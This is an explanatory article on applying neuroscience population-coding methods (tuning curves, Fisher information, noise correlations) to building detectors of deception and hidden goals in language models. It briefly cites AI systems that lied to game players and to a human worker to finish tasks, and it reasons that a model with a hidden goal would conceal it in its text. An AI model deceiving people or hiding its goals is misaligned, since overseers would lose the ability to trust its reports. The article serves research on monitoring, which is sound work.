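# Reading goals and deception in language models with population-coding methods from neuroscience

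## What is a population code, and why look for one in a language model?

A population code represents a quantity in the joint activity of many units, each of which responds to a broad range of that quantity's values. The idea comes from neuroscience, where a standard example is the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Each cell there changes its firing for reaches in almost every direction, but neuroscientists can estimate the direction of a monkey's reach to within about 16 degrees by combining the activity of a couple of hundred cells. They have also developed mathematics to describe how each unit responds, how precisely the whole group can convey a quantity (its Fisher information), and what happens when the units fluctuate together.

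Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also compute with long lists of numbers in which a single entry rarely means much. Researchers search these numbers for signs that a model is lying or working towards a goal it does not disclose. One approach is to find a single interpretable feature with a label such as "deception" and monitor it. The approach from neuroscience would be to pool many units, weighting each by how it responds and how it varies with the others. Does the pooled reading track goals and deception better than the single feature?

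### One cell or many

The purest example of the single-cell view is the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, from any angle and in any clothes. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed character in Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards, Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same kind of cell in 1967.

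In a population code, only the pattern across many neurons identifies a particular grandmother. One neuron responds somewhat to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women. Horace Barlow took a position between the single-cell and population views. He thought that a single cell could not represent a percept with many dimensions, but suggested that a small number of fairly specialised cells could.

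The best evidence for specialised cells comes from studies of people. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One unit responded to all seven photographs showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and hardly at all to the other 80 pictures. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

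They measured this selectivity with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is also the standard score for lie detectors in language models. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case (here, a picture of Aniston) scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Aniston unit had an AUROC of 1.00, so it fired more for the Aniston picture in all or all but a couple of the 560 possible pairs.

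Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that this was a grandmother cell, though it looks like one. Of their 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. Of those, 51 responded consistently to a particular person, animal, building or object, and 8 of the 51 responded to two different ones. A half-hour session covers only a tiny fraction of what a patient can recognise, so a cell that responds to something in the session probably responds to other things too. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. So the label was too narrow, even though the cell had a perfect score under it, and labels on features in language models could be too narrow in the same way.

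### Reading a direction from many cells

Cells in the motor cortex look quite different. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements and Cell Discharge*, trained monkeys to move a handle from the centre of a surface to one of eight lights around it. Of 323 cells active in the task, 241 fired most for one preferred direction, and less and less as the movement turned away from it. The plot of a unit's average response against the quantity being represented is its tuning curve. These curves were bell-shaped and wide enough to overlap, and cells that fired for only one of the eight directions were rare. For about three quarters of the tuned cells a cosine fitted well:

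rate = b + k·cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's average rate over all directions, and k is how far its peak rate exceeds that average.

One cell like this is not enough to determine the direction of movement. An intermediate rate fits a movement to either side of the preferred direction, and a random drop in firing looks the same as a change in direction. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) addressed this by combining the activity of many cells. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to its current rate minus b, so a cell firing below its average contributes an arrow that points backwards. The sum of the arrows is called the population vector, and its direction is the estimate of the movement's direction.

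One cell in the 1986 experiment had b = 17.37 and k = 17.25 impulses per second. A simple example uses four imaginary cells with both values rounded to 17. The cells prefer right, up, left and down, and the arm moves in a direction 30° above rightward.

| Preferred direction | Rate (impulses/s) | Rate minus 17 | Rightward part of arrow | Upward part of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0°) | 31.7 | +14.7 | +14.7 | 0 |
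| Up (90°) | 25.5 | +8.5 | 0 | +8.5 |
| Left (180°) | 2.3 | −14.7 | +14.7 | 0 |
| Down (270°) | 8.5 | −8.5 | 0 | +8.5 |
| Sum | | | 29.4 | 17.0 |

The angle whose tangent is 17.0/29.4 is 30°, the true direction. The "left" cell barely fires, and its near-silence contributes as much as the firing of the "right" cell.

Suppose the "right" cell fires 5 impulses per second too few. Someone reading that cell alone would infer an angle of about 55° and couldn't tell whether the arm was going up or down. The population vector moves only to about 35°. If all four cells fire 5 impulses per second too many, the errors cancel completely, because each cell has an opposite. But if the four rates drift together towards the pattern for 40°, the error can't be detected from the sum.

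In the real experiment, the monkeys reached for buttons in three dimensions, and 224 of the 282 cells fitted the cosine rule. The population vector differed from the direction of movement by an average of 15.8° across eight directions. With only 12 cells drawn at random from the 224, the average error rose to 29.7°. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner recorded the cells one at a time and combined the recordings afterwards, so the experiment could not show how the cells' activity fluctuated together on a given reach.

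When a monkey had to wait between half a second and three seconds before moving, the population vector during the wait already pointed in the direction of the coming movement. This is directly relevant to reading goals, because the experimenters could read a plan from the cells while the arm was still.

### Cells that respond to mixtures

Tuning in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, is more complicated than a cosine curve for direction. A typical cell there responds to a combination of things, such as which object the animal saw and what it now has to do about it. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied this mixed selectivity in monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after removing individual cells' selectivity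 for it.

Mixed units also let a simple readout make distinctions it otherwise couldn't. Suppose that unit T is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, and unit S is 1 when the speaker asserts the statement and 0 when the speaker denies it. A report is false if the speaker asserts a false statement or denies a true one. No threshold on a weighted sum of T and S can separate false reports from true ones. If we add a mixed unit M that is 1 only when T and S are both 1, the sum T + S − 2M is 1 for both kinds of false report and 0 otherwise. This readout depends on M, even though a unit like M looks hard to interpret in isolation.

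Rigotti and colleagues measured this flexibility by counting how many two-way splits of the task conditions a linear classifier could learn from the recordings. The count fell on trials where the animal made an error. Ebitz and Hayden (2021) warn in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* that a classifier can also fail because the responses are noisier, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the representation had become simpler.

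Ebitz and Hayden use "population doctrine" for the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the basic unit of computation. Researchers who take this approach plot the activity of all cells as a single point in a space with one axis per cell. A coding dimension is a direction in that space along which the point moves as some quantity changes. Researchers find it by fitting a model that predicts the quantity from the recordings, and cells with no clear tuning of their own can contribute to it. Ebitz and Hayden describe a study in which projecting the activity of visual cortex cells onto such a dimension gave a measure of a monkey's attention on each trial. This measure predicted how accurately and how fast the monkey would detect a faint change.

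### The numbers inside a language model

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through many layers. In a transformer, the usual design, a layer reads the current vector and adds its own output to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the layer

Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The activation at a given layer and token is the list of numbers the model computes there. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that these vectors are population codes in the neuroscientific sense, and that the human brain encodes language in a similar way. Their argument concerns grammar and meaning, and may not extend to honesty.

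Most of the numbers in an activation don't stand for a single thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. A model may have use for many more features than it has dimensions, and it can fit them in by giving each feature a direction instead of its own axis. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

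When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other. Suppose five features have directions spread evenly around a plane, 72° apart. If one feature is on at strength 1 and the rest are off, measuring along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72° = 0.31, although neither neighbouring feature is on. Measuring along the two far directions gives −0.81. A network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from each measurement and setting everything below zero to zero. This works when few features are on at once. Elhage and colleagues found this dependence in small networks trained on artificial data. When features were usually on together, the networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. They represented more features as each feature was on less often.

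Some researchers call superposition closely related to population codes, but the two are different properties, and a network can have one, both or neither. Superposition means that many features share a small number of dimensions, while a population code means that many units together encode one quantity.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network used to undo superposition. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In a common version, it first computes strengths f = max(0, Ex + c), where E is a learned table of weights and c is a list of offsets. It then rebuilds the activation as Df + d, where the columns of D are the dictionary entries and d is another list of offsets. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total of the strengths, so most strengths are zero. The dictionary entries are called SAE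 features, and a person or another language model gives each one a short label after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Measurements are needed to tell whether some of these features have broad, overlapping tuning curves like those in the motor cortex.

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects activations with known labels, for instance from honest and dishonest answers, and fits one weight for each number in the activation. The probe's score for a new case is the weighted sum of the numbers in its activation. The weights define what Ebitz and Hayden call a coding dimension. The population vector is also a linear readout. To get its rightward part, we multiply each cell's (rate − b) by a fixed number and add the results. But each fixed number comes from that cell's own tuning, whereas a probe's weights are usually fitted together.

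### What there is to read, and why the text is not enough

A value-relevant feature is anything a model represents that bears on what it pursues or whether it is honest. This includes a goal, a conflict between instructions, and a knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model makes while representing it as false. "Feature" here is broader than "SAE feature", because a goal may correspond to one SAE feature, a direction that matches none, or a pattern across many.

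A language model's text is poor evidence of its goals or of whether it is being deceptive. If a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the same words could be a mistake, a line in a story or a lie. Asking the model for its reasons only produces more text, and a model with a hidden goal would have reason to hide it there too. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites systems that gave false information to other players to win a game, and to a human worker to get a task done. If the mistake, the story line and the lie differ anywhere, they differ in what the model computed while producing the sentence.

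That is a reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't guarantee what we will find. Neuroscientists can decode the value of an option from many brain regions, but Ebitz and Hayden point out that such a signal may be a by-product of making the choice and play no part in causing it.

One kind of detector takes a single SAE feature with a fitting label and flags a case when the feature's strength passes a threshold. The other computes a score from many units or features, with weights that reflect how each responds and how they vary together. Both are tested on the same honest and dishonest cases, and the one with the higher AUROC separates them better. Unlike a grandmother cell, an SAE feature is already a weighted sum over every number in the activation, so the choice is between one direction learned without honesty labels and a readout built to separate honest from dishonest cases.

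Adding up the scores of many weak features can separate lies from honest answers much better than any one feature does. If ten features each have an AUROC of only 0.64, and their scores follow bell curves and fluctuate independently, their sum has an AUROC of 0.87. When the fluctuations are shared, the gain can shrink to almost nothing. The gain also depends on deception being spread over many features, because if one feature captured it fully, the other nine would add only noise.

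One drawback of a pooled readout is that it needs labelled examples. If the dishonest answers in the training set are longer than the honest ones, or concern other topics, the fitted weights will partly track length or topic. A single labelled feature is easier to inspect, because one can read the texts that activate it, but such an inspection can mislead, as the Aniston cell shows.

### Proposals to bring the two fields together

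Several groups have urged interpretability researchers to borrow from neuroscience, though their advice differs. Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in 2023. According to He and colleagues, it was inspired by a school of neuroscience that explains cognition through the states of whole populations of neurons. Researchers who use it start with a concept, look for its representation in the model, and then try to edit that representation, rather than working up from small circuits.

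He and colleagues recommend the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme for analyzing a system by the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Vilas and colleagues made a similar case for the scheme in the same year. He and colleagues use deception as their worked example. The problem level covers what would count as lying for a model and what function the lie serves. The procedure level covers how the model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how the two combine into an answer. The parts level covers whether those representations sit in a few places or are distributed throughout the model, as in the old dispute about grandmother cells in the brain. He and colleagues judged that most earlier research had studied the parts and very little had studied the problem. That gap matters for deception detectors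 because researchers have to decide what a lie is before they can label training examples as lies.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, also draw on theoretical neuroscience, but they favour analysing single features. They argue from theory that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features of their data up to a linear transformation. They recommend sparse coding to separate those features and call for numerical measures of how interpretable the result is. In an earlier study they cite, people asked to spot the word that did not belong in a group were right 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse ones.

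Another result in the same survey suggests that legible features may not be the best detectors. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues compared sparse word vectors with ordinary compressed ones. The sparse vectors scored 92% on a test of interpretability, compared with 46% for the compressed ones, but the two kinds predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well.

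## How much can be read from a population whose units vary together?

How precisely we can read a quantity from a population depends on how the units' average responses change with the quantity and how the units fluctuate when the quantity stays the same. Neuroscientists combine the two in one number, the linear Fisher information, which limits the precision of any estimate that is a weighted sum of the responses.

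### From tuning curves to a limit on precision

Let s be the quantity, such as the direction of a reach, and let r be the list of responses of N units on one trial. The average of r over many trials with the same s is f(s), which is simply the list of the units' tuning curves. The slope f′ lists how much each unit's average response changes per unit of s. The noise covariance Σ is an N × N table. Its diagonal contains each unit's variance at a fixed s. Every other entry contains the covariance of two units, which is their noise correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. (A language model computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so what should count as noise there is a separate question.)

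Near a reference value s₀, a linear estimate of s has the form

ŝ = s₀ + wᵀ(r − f(s₀))

where w is a list of weights, and wᵀx means "multiply matching entries and add them up". If s rises by a small amount Δ, the average estimate rises by wᵀf′ · Δ. The estimate is therefore right on average, or unbiased, only if wᵀf′ = 1. Its variance from trial to trial is wᵀΣw.

Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, look for the weights that make this variance as small as possible while keeping wᵀf′ = 1. The solution is

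w = Σ⁻¹f′ / (f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′)

and the variance that remains is 1/(f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′). Linear Fisher information is the inverse of that variance:

I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′

If I is 100, for example, the standard deviation of any unbiased linear estimate is at least 0.1 in the units of s. The best readout, whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, reaches this limit. The derivation does not assume that the noise is Gaussian.

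The limit applies only to weighted sums. The full Fisher information bounds every unbiased estimate, including nonlinear ones, and can be higher than the linear Fisher information. Kanitscheider and colleagues give faces as an example. Cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, carry information about a face, but extracting it takes elaborate nonlinear processing, so the linear Fisher information about faces in V1 is low.

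When the units fluctuate independently, the linear Fisher information I is the sum over units of squared tuning-curve slope divided by variance. A unit with a steep tuning curve therefore contributes more than one with a high response. For example, a motor cortex cell with cosine tuning carries no linear Fisher information about small changes around its preferred direction, because its tuning curve is flat at the peak.

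During a reach at 30°, the four imaginary cells that prefer right, up, left and down have slopes of −8.5, 14.7, 8.5 and −14.7 impulses per second per radian. If each cell fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 5 impulses per second, I is 578/25 = 23.1, and the best estimate has a standard deviation of 0.21 radians, or 12°. The best weights are proportional to the slopes. The population vector gives these same weights to small changes in firing, so it is the best linear readout for these cells. This would not generally hold if some cells were noisier than others, or if the cells fluctuated together.

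### Two classes instead of a continuous quantity

A lie detector usually has to separate two classes rather than estimate a continuous quantity. In that case, the difference between the class averages, δ, replaces the slope, and Σ is the average of the two within-class covariances:

d-prime² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here d-prime is the distance between the class averages along the best readout, measured in standard deviations within a class. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which is Fisher's linear discriminant. Interpretability researchers have tried the same Σ⁻¹ correction on probes for language models. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, AUROC = Φ(d-prime/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

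Squared d-primes, unlike AUROCs, add up across independent units. A feature with an AUROC of 0.64 has a d-prime² of 0.257, so ten independent features like it have a combined d-prime² of 2.57, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.87.

Suppose instead that every pair of the ten has a noise correlation of 0.1. The general formula for N such features is

d-prime² = 0.257N / (1 + 0.1(N − 1))

which gives 1.35 for ten features and an AUROC of 0.79. With a correlation of 0.5, the AUROC is only 0.69. Adding more features doesn't solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.1, the formula approaches 2.57 as N grows, so even a million features would do no better than ten independent ones.

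### When shared noise hurts and when it helps

In that example, all the features rise together when the model lies, and their noise also rises and falls together. Other combinations of slopes and noise behave differently. The table shows four pairs of slopes for two units, each with a variance of 1 and with a noise correlation of 0.5 between them. The last column gives the information available to someone who chooses the weights as if the units were independent.

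| Slopes | Information if independent | Information with correlation 0.5 | Best weights (up to scale) | Information if the readout ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.33 | (1, 1) | 1.33 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 4 | (1, −1) | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.33 | (2, −1) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | (1, 0) | 3.57 |

With slopes (1, 1), the best readout adds the two responses, so the shared noise adds up along with the signal. With slopes (1, −1), the best readout subtracts one response from the other, so much of the shared noise cancels and the information doubles.

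The second unit in the third row doesn't respond to s, but it is still useful because it shares noise with the first unit. Subtracting half of its response from the first unit's response removes that shared noise. A search for features that individually respond to deception would discard the second unit.

In the last row, the second unit responds to s but adds no information to the 4 that the first carries on its own. A readout that ignores the correlation still gives the second unit some weight, which lowers the information to 3.57. Pooling two informative units with the wrong weights can therefore be worse than reading the better one alone.

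Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, derive a general rule for what a new unit adds. In words, we first predict the new unit's response from the others as well as a weighted sum allows. What is left over has its own slope and its own variance, and

added information = (left-over slope)² / (left-over variance)

For slopes (2, 1), the best prediction of the second unit is half the first, which has a slope of 1. The second unit's slope is also 1, so the left-over slope is zero. For slopes (1, 0), the prediction has a slope of 0.5 and the second unit has a slope of 0, which leaves −0.5. The left-over variance is 0.75, so the gain is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, as in the table. The added information is never negative, so including another unit can't make a readout with the right weights worse.

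The same rules can be put geometrically. The noise in a population has a set of perpendicular directions along which it varies without correlation, like the long and short axes of an ellipse. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are their angles to f′, then

I = |f′|² × (cos²θ₁/λ₁ + cos²θ₂/λ₂ + …)

For the two units, the noise has a variance of 1.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1). Slopes of (1, 1) lie entirely along the noisier direction and give 2/1.5 = 1.33. Slopes of (1, −1) lie entirely along the less noisy direction and give 2/0.5 = 4. The total noise is the same in both cases.

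### Noise that looks like a change in the quantity

The worst noise moves all the units in exactly the way that a real change in s would. This happens to the four motor cortex cells if their rates drift together from the pattern for 30° to the pattern for 40°. To include such noise, we add a term to the covariance:

Σ = Σ₀ + εf′f′ᵀ

It is as if s itself jittered from trial to trial with variance ε. Neuroscientists call this component differential or information-limiting correlations.

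Its effect takes one line to derive. For any weights w, the variance of the estimate is now wᵀΣ₀w + ε(wᵀf′)². An unbiased readout must have wᵀf′ = 1, so the second term is always ε, whatever the weights. The smallest possible variance is therefore 1/I₀ + ε, where I₀ is the information without the extra noise, and

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

This never exceeds 1/ε, which is 100 when ε = 0.01. With that ε, an I₀ of 100 becomes 50, and an I₀ of 1,000 becomes about 91. Making the population ten times larger again would raise the result to 99. The ten correlated features with equal d-primes are another example, with ε = 0.1/0.257 = 0.39 and a ceiling of 2.57.

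Very small correlations are enough to limit the information in this way. Suppose each unit has a variance of about 1 and a slope of 0.3. With ε = 0.01, the extra covariance between two units is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009. A correlation that small would go unnoticed in a single pair, but across all pairs it halves the information in a population of about 1,100 otherwise independent units and keeps the information below 100 in any larger population.

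*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives a good reason to expect noise of this kind in the brain. Cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise, so downstream neurons, however many there are, can't distinguish an error in the input from a real change in the stimulus.

### Estimating information from limited data

In practice, f′ and Σ have to be estimated from a limited number of trials. Putting the estimates directly into f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′ gives a result that is too high on average, for two reasons. First, the formula squares the slopes. A unit with a true slope of zero will have a measured slope slightly above or below zero, and either error becomes positive when squared. Second, the formula inverts the covariance. With few trials, the measured responses vary very little in some directions by chance, and the inverse makes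 those directions look highly informative.

The usual remedy is to fit a readout on some trials and test it on others. With few trials, this underestimates the information because the fitted weights aren't the best ones. In a simulated population of 50 neurons, Kanitscheider and colleagues needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons before the estimate reached 90% of the true information.

They therefore calculated the size of the upward error and removed it. Let there be T trials for each of two stimuli that differ by Δs, and let m and S be the measured slopes and covariance. The corrected estimate is

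Î = mᵀS⁻¹m × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/(T·Δs²)

The multiplication corrects for the inversion, and the subtraction corrects for the squaring. A *Correction (2016)* fixes a factor of two in the original paper's definition of the two stimuli, with no effect on the results. For two classes, we replace m with the measured difference between their averages and subtract 2N/T.

The errors can be large. Suppose 100 units carry no information about whether a statement is a lie, and we have 100 examples of each class. The subtracted term is 2 and the multiplier is 97/198 = 0.49, so the uncorrected d-prime² will average 2/0.49 = 4.1. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, when the true value is 0.5.

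In the simulation with 50 neurons and 250 trials per stimulus, the corrected estimate was within 11% of the truth and the train-and-test estimate within 24%. The train-and-test method needed 1,000 trials to match the corrected estimate's accuracy. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried both methods on 52 units in the V1 of an anaesthetised macaque, with 900 trials for each of two orientations. The corrected estimate came within 10% of its final value after 100 trials. Even with all 900, the information estimated from the readout's performance on its training trials differed by 18% from the information estimated from its performance on test trials.

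The correction assumes Gaussian noise, but it worked well on real neurons except when they hardly fired. With N units and T trials per class, the error of the estimate becomes infinite when T falls to (N + 5)/2, so an activation with 4,000 numbers needs more than 2,000 examples per class. When T is below N, a train-and-test estimate may be more accurate.

Both methods are useful for testing detectors. A score on fresh examples measures how well a particular set of weights works. The corrected estimate is for the best linear readout possible with unlimited data, and a large gap between the two suggests that more training examples would help.

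### Does information in the cortex level off?

In 2014, Moreno-Bote and colleagues introduced the formula with the ceiling and proposed that only noise along f′ can limit the information in a large population. They proved this for particular kinds of covariance. Moosavi and colleagues have since proved it for any fixed population that we sample in larger and larger portions. They showed that if the information keeps rising towards a finite limit, the covariance must contain a term εf′f′ᵀ, where ε is one over that limit. Researchers still dispute whether real populations have such a limit.

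Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting*, recorded from V1 in four awake mice while faint stripes drifted across a screen in one of eight directions. They recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in each of 16 sessions. They measured how much information the neurons carried for distinguishing directions 45° apart, before and after shuffling each neuron's responses among trials with the same stimulus. Shuffling preserves each neuron's tuning curve and variance but destroys the noise correlations. Information in the shuffled data grew in proportion to the number of neurons, while information in the original data grew more slowly.

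To test for a ceiling, they assumed that each neuron would contribute a constant amount c on average if there were no limiting noise. The ceiling formula then becomes

1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I_∞

where I_N is the information in N neurons and I_∞ is the ceiling. A plot of 1/I_N against 1/N should be a straight line, and where it meets the axis shows 1/I_∞. The points fitted a line almost perfectly and met the axis above zero. Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons carry 95% of the information, out of hundreds of thousands in mouse V1.

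That is a long way to extrapolate from about 330 neurons. The fit also doesn't rule out unlimited growth. According to Moosavi and colleagues, I₀ could grow in ways other than cN, so a curve with a ceiling can fit a limited range of population sizes very well even when no ceiling exists. A statistical comparison that accounts for the models' flexibility favoured the ceiling only slightly in one example session, though it also favoured the ceiling for almost every pair of directions in the other sessions.

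Kafashan and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on extrapolation. They selected neurons one at a time, always adding the neuron that most improved discrimination between 0° and 45°. About 30% of the neurons captured 90% of the recorded information for that discrimination, but the same neurons captured only about 55% of the information for telling 45° from 90°. When they selected neurons for all directions together, they needed about as many as when they sampled at random. A small set of units can therefore seem nearly sufficient for the distinction used to select it but be much less useful for a closely related one.

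In *High precision coding in visual cortex* (2021), Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues recorded from far more cells, up to 50,000 at a time. They could decode differences in orientation as small as 0.35° from V1 and 0.37° from higher visual areas. Kafashan and colleagues had estimated a threshold of about 15° for drift direction from their example recording, though with different stimuli. Mice need differences almost 100 times larger than 0.35° to tell orientations apart. In an earlier version based on about 20,000 neurons, Stringer and colleagues concluded that the brain areas that read V1, rather than noise in V1, limit a mouse's perception. Marius Pachitariu, a member of the team, told Janelia, the research campus where they work, that other studies may have reached a different conclusion because they recorded from fewer neurons.

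The most recent analysis, by Moosavi and colleagues, uses the same group's recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice. The mice saw gratings tilted between 43° and 47°, with around 1,000 trials per degree. They examined how the noise along each direction grows with population size and how closely each direction lines up with f′. Both followed power laws. A direction's share of the signal, cos²θ, was proportional to λ^γ, where λ is the variance along that direction, so a higher γ places more of the signal in the noisiest directions. Information reaches a ceiling only if γ exceeds a critical value. In one mouse, γ was 1.42 and the critical value was 1.86. The other four mice also fell below their critical values.

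By this calculation, information in V1 grows roughly as N^0.52 with no ceiling. Doubling the neurons would raise the information by about 43% and reduce the error of the best estimate by about 16%. The result held after a correction for limited data. Moosavi and colleagues also simulated a population with no ceiling and applied the method that Rumyantsev and colleagues had used in 2020 to report one. That method, which first reduces the data to fewer dimensions, produced a ceiling in the simulated population too.

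Moosavi and colleagues are extrapolating too, since they estimated γ from groups of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons and assume that the power laws continue. The eye supplies limited information, so the information in V1 must eventually reach a ceiling, and the dispute is whether noise in the cortex imposes a lower one. In all the studies, each added V1 neuron contributes less information than the one before. For a detector that pools a few hundred or a few thousand units, this matters more than where the ceiling lies.

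### Redundancy after learning

One might expect learning to remove shared noise that hurts performance. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, found the opposite. They followed two monkeys for weeks as each learned two tasks, telling horizontal from vertical patterns and telling one diagonal from the other. Electrodes recorded from V4, an intermediate visual area. For each session, they calculated

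redundancy = information after shuffling − real information

using the same number of units throughout each task, between 17 and 55. To do this they extended Kanitscheider and colleagues' correction to unequal numbers of trials, which would also be useful for detectors when lies are rarer than honest answers.

Redundancy was close to zero at the start of all four training periods and rose during each. It correlated with how well the monkey had learned the task, with coefficients between 0.61 and 0.74. By the end, about half of the average neuron's information was redundant. Average noise correlations did not change consistently, so measuring them alone would not have revealed the effect.

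Although redundancy rose with learning, the real information in the recorded neurons also increased in three of the four periods, and the information in individual neurons increased even faster. Liu and colleagues explain this with a model in which higher brain areas send their current estimate of the stimulus back to V4, so that each neuron also carries some of the other neurons' information. This fits the finding that redundancy didn't consistently increase when the monkeys merely watched the patterns. In their simulation of 256 neurons, the whole population lost some information while small samples of it gained information.

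When units carry overlapping information, a single unit is a better detector and pooling adds less. If a language model spread a signal such as "this statement is false" across its activations in the same way, a good single feature could detect it almost as well as a pooled readout, but that wouldn't show that the signal was confined to one place.

Shared noise can even help the next stage of processing. *Theory of enhanced-by-coincidence neural information transmission* (Ibáñez-Berganza, Bondanelli and Panzeri, 2025) analysed a model neuron that fires when several inputs arrive close together, which happens more often when the inputs are correlated. Under some conditions, including low input rates and moderately strong correlations, the neuron's output distinguished two stimuli better with correlations than without them, even though the correlations reduced the information in the inputs.

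### What Fisher information leaves out

Linear Fisher information is a local measure: it uses the slopes and covariance at one value of s and treats the tuning curves as straight lines around it. This approximation can be inaccurate farther from that value. For example, the motor cortex cell that prefers rightward reaches has a slope of −8.5 impulses per second per radian at 30°. On a straight line with that slope, a shortfall of 5 impulses per second would imply an error of 34°, but on the actual cosine curve the error is 25°. D-prime compares two classes, so there is no slope to approximate, but it applies only to those two classes.

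A linear measure can also miss a distinction completely. For example, unit T might be on when a statement is true and unit S on when the speaker asserts it, so that a report is false when exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit averages 0.5 for both false and true reports. The difference δ and d-prime are therefore both zero, although the two units together identify every false report.

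Shannon information, also called mutual information, has neither restriction. It measures how much the responses reduce our uncertainty about which stimulus occurred, averaged over all the stimuli. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimated it for 8,991 neurons in mouse visual cortex and 32 orientations. On average, 63 neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty, and 613 brought the information to within 1% of its maximum. The information levels off even though their calculation assumes no noise correlations, because 32 equally likely stimuli involve only 5 bits of uncertainty, and the responses can't remove more than that.

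AUROC and the percentage of correct answers both level off because neither can go above 100%. Kafashan and colleagues found that the percentage correct flattened out for both the real and the shuffled data, while Fisher information kept rising linearly for the shuffled data. So a detector's AUROC leveling off as we add features isn't evidence of information-limiting correlations. We would have to plot d-prime² against the number of features to check for them.

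Shannon information and Fisher information often rise together. *Efficient coding under constraint drives neural systems towards criticality and sloppiness* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation in which Shannon information depends on half the logarithm of Fisher information, averaged over the stimuli. Under this approximation, doubling the Fisher information for every stimulus adds half a bit of Shannon information.

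Strong noise correlations break this link. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, studied pairs of cells whose tuning curves overlap. If ρₙ is the noise correlation and ρₛ is the correlation between the cells' average responses across stimuli, the change in Shannon information is roughly proportional to

ρₙ(ρₙ − βρₛ)

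where β is at most 1 and gets smaller as the cells become more reliable. For cells with similar tuning, a weak positive noise correlation makes this negative, in line with the (1, 1) row of the two-unit table. Once ρₙ exceeds βρₛ, the correlation starts to help. Mahuas and colleagues found both effects in a rat retina, where the same neighbouring cells generally lost information from their noise correlations when the stimulus was a flickering checkerboard and gained it when the stimulus was a set of moving discs. In simulations, even information-limiting correlations raised the Shannon information once they were strong enough, although they always lowered the Fisher information.

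When two units have positively correlated noise, the sum of their responses is noisier than it would be if their noise were independent, and the difference is less noisy. Across a varied set of stimuli, some distinctions depend on the sum and others on the difference, and the gains can outweigh the losses. In Mahuas and colleagues' model of a large population, noise correlations improved the encoding of fine detail at the expense of broad features. A detector that only has to separate lies from honest answers needs just one distinction, so if the correlations make that one noisier, better encoding of the others doesn't help.

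## What corresponds to a stimulus, a neuron and noise in a language model?

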